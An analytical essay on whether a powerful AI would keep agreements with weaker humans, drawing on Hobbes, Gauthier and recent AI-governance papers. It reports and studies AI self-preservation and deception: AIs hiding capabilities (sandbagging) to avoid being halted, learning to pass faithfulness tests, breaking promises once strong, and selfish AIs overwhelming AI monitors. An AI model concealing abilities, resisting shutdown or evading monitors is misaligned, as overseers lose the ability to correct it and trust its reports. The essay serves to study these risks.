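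The power in question was small, and the competitor could presumably have found another wholesaler. To test the argument about a growing AI, an experimenter would have to let a model make an agreement while it was weak, then raise its strength step by step on a schedule disclosed to the model, until its partner had no power over it. A second group of models would play the same game at constant strength, to check whether models break long agreements even when their power doesn't grow. If the first group kept its agreements early on and broke them late, while the second kept them throughout, growing power would be the most likely cause.

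Even this experiment would give the model power only inside a game. If the model kept its word to the end, the experimenter would still have to find out whether it had believed its partner was helpless or guessed that somebody outside the game could switch it off.

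## Can a strong agent be bound by something other than its interest?

The models that broke small promises in simulated business had little selfish reason to keep them, and nothing else in them reliably made them do so. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that something other than a selfish reason can lead a rational agent to keep its promises. He accepted the Foole's standard, that an agent's own benefit decides what is reasonable, but he applied it first to dispositions (settled ways of choosing) and only then to single acts.

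In *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Zenzinger sets out Gauthier's complaint that Hobbes should have said it is rational to keep a covenant even when keeping it brings no benefit, provided that the agent benefits from being disposed to keep covenants. Without that claim, the Foole can still ask what he gains by keeping a particular covenant, and so escape Hobbes's argument.

### The constrained maximiser

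A straightforward maximiser always does what will benefit it most. It may keep its word for years to protect its reputation, but Gauthier says this is not real constraint, because the agent is only taking a longer view of its interest. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement with anyone it expects to do the same, even when it could gain by breaking the agreement. It refuses to cooperate with anyone else, so it is hard to exploit.

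Suppose agents can see each other's dispositions and meet once in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two constrained maximisers receive 3 each. A straightforward maximiser receives 1 from every meeting, because the others can see its disposition and won't cooperate with it. An agent that could choose its disposition once and for all would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

People can read one another only in part, which Gauthier called being translucent. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability m. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for its own kind with probability e, cooperates and receives 0 while the other takes 5. In all other meetings both sides receive 1. A constrained maximiser then averages

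1 + 2rm − (1 − r)e,

and a straightforward one averages 1 + 4re. Constraint pays when

m/e > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if they are more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise a fellow cooperator (m) as to fall for a cheat (e). With m at 80 per cent and e at 20 per cent, constrained maximisers have an average payoff of 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If e rises to 40 per cent, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and the Foole is right that breaking agreements can serve an agent's interest.

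| Share of constrained maximisers | m/e must exceed | Highest tolerable e when m is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 39% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 32% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 12% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 1.6% |

A larger prize makes the condition much stricter. If exploiting a partner is worth 5,000 instead of 5, and half the population is constrained, m/e must exceed 2,500. With m at 80 per cent, an agent could misread a cheat only about once in 3,000 meetings and still meet the condition. The condition is again hardest to meet in the Foole's favourite case, where the prize is a kingdom.

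Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that agents can exploit each other by accident, as when two constrained maximisers meet and only one recognises the other. He still finds Gauthier's argument defective, because it may work only for a single newcomer among people who follow fixed rules and do not choose their dispositions rationally. This objection is serious. As r falls towards zero, the required ratio rises without limit, so in a population of only straightforward maximisers nobody gains by being the first to change.

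### Dropping the disposition

The calculation assumes that an agent keeps the disposition it chose. Zenzinger, following Richmond Campbell, describes what happens if the agent can change it. If one agent sees that another is a constrained maximiser and commits itself to cooperating, the second agent, which still wants the same things as before, will drop its constraint and take the 5. The first agent foresees this and so never commits itself.

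Gauthier's main answer is that a constrained maximiser does not reconsider whether to keep an agreement when the time comes to perform. On his view, if it was rational to adopt a disposition, the acts that express it are rational too. Zenzinger finds no explicit argument in Gauthier that an agent must also be unable to change its disposition, and supplies one. If an agent can gain from a disposition only by giving up the power to drop it, the agent has reason to give up that power. *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that he later went further, calling the orthodox maximising theory mistaken and holding that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is the rational choice.

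Gauthier's main answer is hard to accept. If somebody pays an agent enough, it may have good reason to become disposed to do something foolish later, but the act will still be foolish. People dealing with a strong AI need not settle this dispute, because they want to know whether it will keep its word, whether or not doing so is rational. It matters more to them whether anyone can build an agent that will not drop its disposition to keep agreements, and whether others can tell that the disposition is genuine, since an agent that only seems constrained gets all the benefits of trust and can still break its word when it would gain by doing so.

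Even a sincere constrained maximiser might break its agreements with partners who had become weak. Gauthier's agent keeps an agreement only if it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated. Suppose an AI agreed to an equal split when it could expect to win 40 per cent in a war, and it can now expect to win 98 per cent. If it repeats the comparison now, it is free to break the agreement, because half is much less than it could win by fighting. People would need an AI that makes the comparison only once, when it makes the agreement.

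Gauthier also limits his argument to fair agreements. *Morals by Convention*, a study of his theory, retells his story of masters who agree to free their slaves on terms that still favour the masters. The slaves will accept any improvement, but once free they have no reason to keep terms they accepted only because they were slaves. Gauthier therefore requires that nobody start bargaining with an advantage gained by making the other side worse off.

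Hobbes disagrees, since he holds that a prisoner who promises a ransom out of fear must pay it. An AI bargaining with an owner who can delete it seems to be in much the same position as Gauthier's slaves. If developers built it to follow Gauthier's theory, it might keep every fair bargain but consider its bargain with its owner void.

### Could people read an AI better than a person?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* remarks that firms and governments may be easier to read than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public before they act. An AI could be easier still, because its developer can record everything it trained on and test it repeatedly, and its weights stay the same until someone changes them. An AI might therefore be able to give up the power to change its mind, which Gauthier's argument requires and people find very hard to do.

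Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any general right to privacy, because an AI could use privacy to hide new and powerful abilities. They add that uncertainty about the other side's strength is itself a cause of war.

When the players are programs, each can make its conduct depend on the other's code. Game theorists call a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. The simplest such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two copies receive 3 each from a single meeting. A player who enters a different program against this one receives at most 1, so nobody gains by switching. This works even if the players never meet again, so it doesn't depend on their patience.

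Exact copying is a fragile basis for trust, because a program that differs by one harmless character counts as an enemy. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that instead run the other player's program to see what it will do. But if one program tries to match its opponent's move while the opponent tries to do the opposite, neither may ever reach a decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of Danielson's designs that do well against many opponents. Both cooperate with their own kind. The first, which approximates Gauthier's constrained maximiser, also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. The second, called reciprocal cooperation, exploits those programs for a payoff of 5.

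This difference matters a great deal to people facing a strong AI. If they cannot punish a breach, they are in much the same position as the program that cooperates unconditionally, since nothing they do depends on what the AI does. An AI like the first program would keep its agreements with them, while an AI like the second, which is the better design by score alone, would exploit them. Yet the two behave identically towards partners who can retaliate, so years of good conduct between equals would not show which one people had built.

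Two AI agents could use similar methods to make commitments that each can verify. Each could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. Trusted hardware could then confirm that the program with that fingerprint is the one running, but this would not show how the program will behave. A language model, unlike a few lines of code, consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The check is also useless once the AI controls the hardware. People have no source code to show in return, so an AI would have to trust them in the ordinary way.

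### How reliable the reading must be

People who perform first need only judge whether the AI will keep its agreement, and how sure they must be depends on how much they would lose if it didn't. Suppose they gain 2 by trusting a faithful AI and lose 100 by trusting an unfaithful one. They should trust it only if they are more than 98 per cent sure that it is faithful.

Suppose that half of all AIs are faithful, and that every faithful AI passes a test but only 5 per cent of the others do. An AI that passes is about 95 per cent likely to be faithful, which is not enough. The test would be good enough only if fewer than 2 per cent of unfaithful AIs passed. If only one AI in ten is faithful, an AI that passes the original test is only 69 per cent likely to be faithful.

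Developers can also spoil a test by using it in training. If they retrain a model until it passes, it may have become faithful or may only have learned to pass, and they can't use the same test to find out which.

An AI can have reason to defeat a test whatever its values. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Let V be what the AI gains by continuing and η the chance that testers detect concealment. If highly capable AIs are not too common, and hiding their ability reduces their payoff by less than (1 − η)V, they all hide it. For example, if V is 100 and testers detect nine attempts in ten, a highly capable AI hides its ability whenever doing so reduces its payoff by less than 10.

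Even a faithful AI conceals its capability if it values continuing to operate and revealing that capability could get it halted, so concealment is not evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni notes that researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, and recommends against halting an AI because of its capability alone.

Examining a model's internal activity might avoid this problem, because an AI may find that activity harder to disguise than its answers. By late 2026 researchers could translate some of it into words, but not reliably enough to rely on for important decisions. On the figures above, a tool that missed one unfaithful AI in twenty would still be inadequate when a breach would do great harm.

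### Training an AI to keep its word

Developers can try to make an AI faithful even if nobody can reliably tell whether they have succeeded. Kohls's *Answering the Foole* discusses the worry that Hobbesians who appeal to reciprocity smuggle a moral assumption into a theory that was supposed to rest on self-interest. Kohls thinks Hobbesians can make such assumptions if they are careful about where they use them. Developers can ignore the worry if they can avoid building a Foole, because they then don't have to persuade the AI that keeping its agreements is in its interest.

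In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue for training AIs to be internally motivated to obey the law. If this worked, an AI would not steal or commit fraud even when no court could punish it, so people could be safe even if they were weaker than the AI.

An AI bound only by the law would keep its agreements only as far as the law required. Since contracts with AI systems are unenforceable at present, it could probably obey the law and still withhold a cure it had promised. Lawmakers could correct that, but a strong AI could also get the law changed, perhaps by lawful persuasion. Hobbes describes the same difficulty with human rulers. He says the sovereign is not subject to the civil laws because he can repeal them, and so can free himself whenever he pleases.

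A narrower aim is an AI that keeps its promises whatever the law says and however strong it becomes. It would keep to the original division even when it could demand a better one for itself, which peace alone does not guarantee.

If the value an AI places on keeping its word takes the place of guilt in Robson's account, then an AI that nobody can catch or punish will break a promise whenever it gains more than that value by doing so. The more the AI can do with what it takes, the more it gains, so any fixed value will eventually be too low to stop it.

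Mohseni proves a similar result about an AI's care for people. The AI gives weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. Let κ be what it can produce for its goal with each unit of resources, let x be the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI, and let b be their welfare at that level. An AI that no longer needs people would rather leave them that share than nothing only if

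α ≥ κx/(κx + b).

In Mohseni's model, b is about 0.63. If x is 0.1, α must be at least 0.61 when κ is 10 and at least 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The required α approaches 1 only if the AI's wants are unlimited and its use for resources grows faster than people's need for them shrinks. Mohseni grants that either assumption could be false.

If an AI weighs its promises against its other goals, they are therefore a poor safeguard once the prize for breaking them is very large. Developers would want the AI to follow a rule against breaking promises, whatever the prize. But an AI with alien goals and absolute respect for its promises might promise very little, word its promises to leave loopholes, and hold people to every foolish bargain they made. Developers would also have to teach the rule with small temptations, since they cannot test a model by giving it a real chance to seize a country.

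Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead design an objective that rewards an AI for increasing people's long-term power to pursue a wide variety of goals. The objective is averse to inequality and risk, and is meant to keep a desirable balance of power between people and AIs. An AI with this objective would preserve the conditions that Hobbes's reply relies on, because it would aim to keep its partners from becoming helpless.

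Power is hard to measure. Mohseni finds that an AI that cares about a measurable substitute for people's welfare is less aligned in practice than it appears, and the same is presumably true of an AI that cares about a measurable substitute for their power. Such an AI might give people many options they could never really use.

Developers' published rules can put obedience ahead of keeping agreements. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at its task rather than work around the rules. If training made a model follow such a code even after it became very capable, people would keep a common power over it. But the model would keep or break its word as its owner chose, so anyone who made an agreement with it would be trusting the owner. Microsoft had not yet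 used the draft in training, so the code restrained only the company.

### Making deals while the AI is weak

People could try to make a deal with a misaligned AI early, offering it resources to use later if it admits that its goals differ from theirs or helps them find such goals in other models. The AI would then perform first, which reverses the usual order and puts people in the Foole's position.

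For the growing AI that can win a single prize of 200, the best plan is worth 23 with a δ of 0.5 and about 148 with a δ of 0.95. If people offer a reward with a present worth of 50 for giving up the plan and confessing, the impatient AI should accept if it is at least 46 per cent sure that they will deliver it. The patient AI should refuse even if it is certain that they will. A small reward would therefore tend to reveal only the less dangerous AIs. To win over the patient one, people must offer more than 148 or lower its expectation of success.

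The AI also has to believe it will receive the reward it is offered for confessing. Once it has confessed, it has little left to bargain with, its owner has good reason to retrain it, and no court will hear its complaint. It may also suspect that the offer is a test. People could put the reward in a trust that the developer cannot touch, and they could stop making false offers in tests. They would have to give something up to do either, but an AI that expects them to break their promise has no reason to confess.

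A deal might also cover how the AI behaves after it becomes strong. Mohseni models this as a commitment problem in which people can halt the development of a stronger AI. If the AI could commit in advance to a later division, people would never halt development when continuing it could have left both sides better off.

Such a commitment device would have to bind an agent that might later outthink its enforcers. Its terms would also reflect each side's strength when they agreed, so Mohseni advises people to build it while they can still halt the AI. The device solves the commitment problem only if someone can build it, which Mohseni assumes in the model.

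### Keeping the AI within reach of its interest

Salib and Goldstein rely on the AI's interest to bind it, and try to stop the AI from becoming too strong for that to work. An AI with contract and property rights would also have duties not to make itself too powerful. The law might forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. To make these duties easier to enforce, the AI might have to record how it used its computing power, cooperate with monitors and hand over copies of its weights. They argue that rights make all this possible by giving the AI something a court can take away.

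Ordinary damages would not be enough, since a secret increase in power may harm nobody at the time. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much closer the violation had brought the AI to being ungovernable. If a forbidden upgrade is worth 100 to an AI and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding it, the penalty must be at least 500 to deter the AI. If the AI owns only 300, a fine cannot deter it unless the chance of discovery is at least one in three. A court could also bar the AI from certain kinds of trade, just as a dishonest lawyer might lose their licence.

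They warn that excessive penalties could make honest trade impossible, though they think a very competent AI would find compliance easy. The larger risk seems to be that the inspectors miss one decisive upgrade, because a court can punish the AI for becoming too powerful only if it discovers the violation while it can still enforce a penalty.

Salib and Goldstein's other proposal is that people's abilities should grow in step with those of AIs. Steady progress by people would not be enough if AIs kept improving faster. If the power of AIs doubled each year while people's power grew by half, the ratio between them would be about four times as large after five years and about eighteen times as large after ten.

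Besides better defences and complementary skills, they mention computer–brain interfaces as one way to keep up. People often retrain slowly, as many did when jobs moved from the United States to China in the early 2000s. But AIs would have reason to help, because they would profit from more useful partners, and people could learn from the prices the AIs offered which skills were worth acquiring.

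This is plausible for skills, but AIs have no similar reason to help people defend themselves against AIs. A selfish AI might make people better engineers without making them any harder to rob.

Mohseni gives a condition that the two proposals would together have to preserve. An AI that does not care about people will leave them the share of resources they need only while that share is smaller than their leverage. Their leverage is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on them plus the fraction they could make it lose in a conflict. Suppose people need 10 per cent of all resources and the AI could produce 95 per cent as much without them. They must then be able to make it lose more than 5 per cent of its output in a conflict. If its output is 100 units, the ability to destroy 20 is more than enough. If its output grows to 10,000, destroying 20 units removes only 0.2 per cent, which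 is too little.

### Who could hold the common power?

Hobbes relied on a common power to secure covenants between strangers, rather than on good character or clever bargains. People create this power by giving up their strength to one man or assembly. Courts might be enough to enforce small contracts with AIs. But only a common power stronger than the AI could hold it to its forbearance, and people could not create one stronger than a high-power AI.

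A government might keep some power over the AI for a time by controlling something it needs, such as computer chips. Mohseni points out that this gives leverage only to whoever controls the supply. If several identical groups can sell the chips, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without an agreement. If one group controls the supply, that group can do well, but everyone else depends on its goodwill. Hobbes accepted a similar danger from his sovereign because he thought civil war was worse.

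Controlling copying might be more effective. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have reason to keep the peace. But someone would still have to prevent secret copying, and a single copy on an unknown computer might defeat the rule.

Another strong AI could enforce agreements, but Mohseni objects that people would then depend on whether that AI cared about them. Sharing enforcement among many AIs would avoid relying on just one. In Mohseni's model, some AIs leave people a share of resources while others keep everything, and AIs that keep more multiply faster. Monitors detect the selfish AIs with probability q and remove a fraction σ of their resources. The selfish AIs spread if σq is smaller than the share the others leave people.

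If that share is 10 per cent and the monitors remove half of what a selfish AI has, they must detect at least one in five. If the monitors come from the AI population and would detect two in five if all were honest, the system can recover as long as fewer than half of the AIs are selfish. Past that point, too few honest monitors remain and the selfish AIs take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. People are the obvious choice, but they would have to understand what much more capable systems were doing.

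People could also make the AI itself the common power. Hobbes's sovereign promises his subjects nothing, so he cannot break a covenant with them. An AI in that position would have no covenant to keep, and once it no longer needed people, it would also lack a human monarch's reason to look after his subjects.
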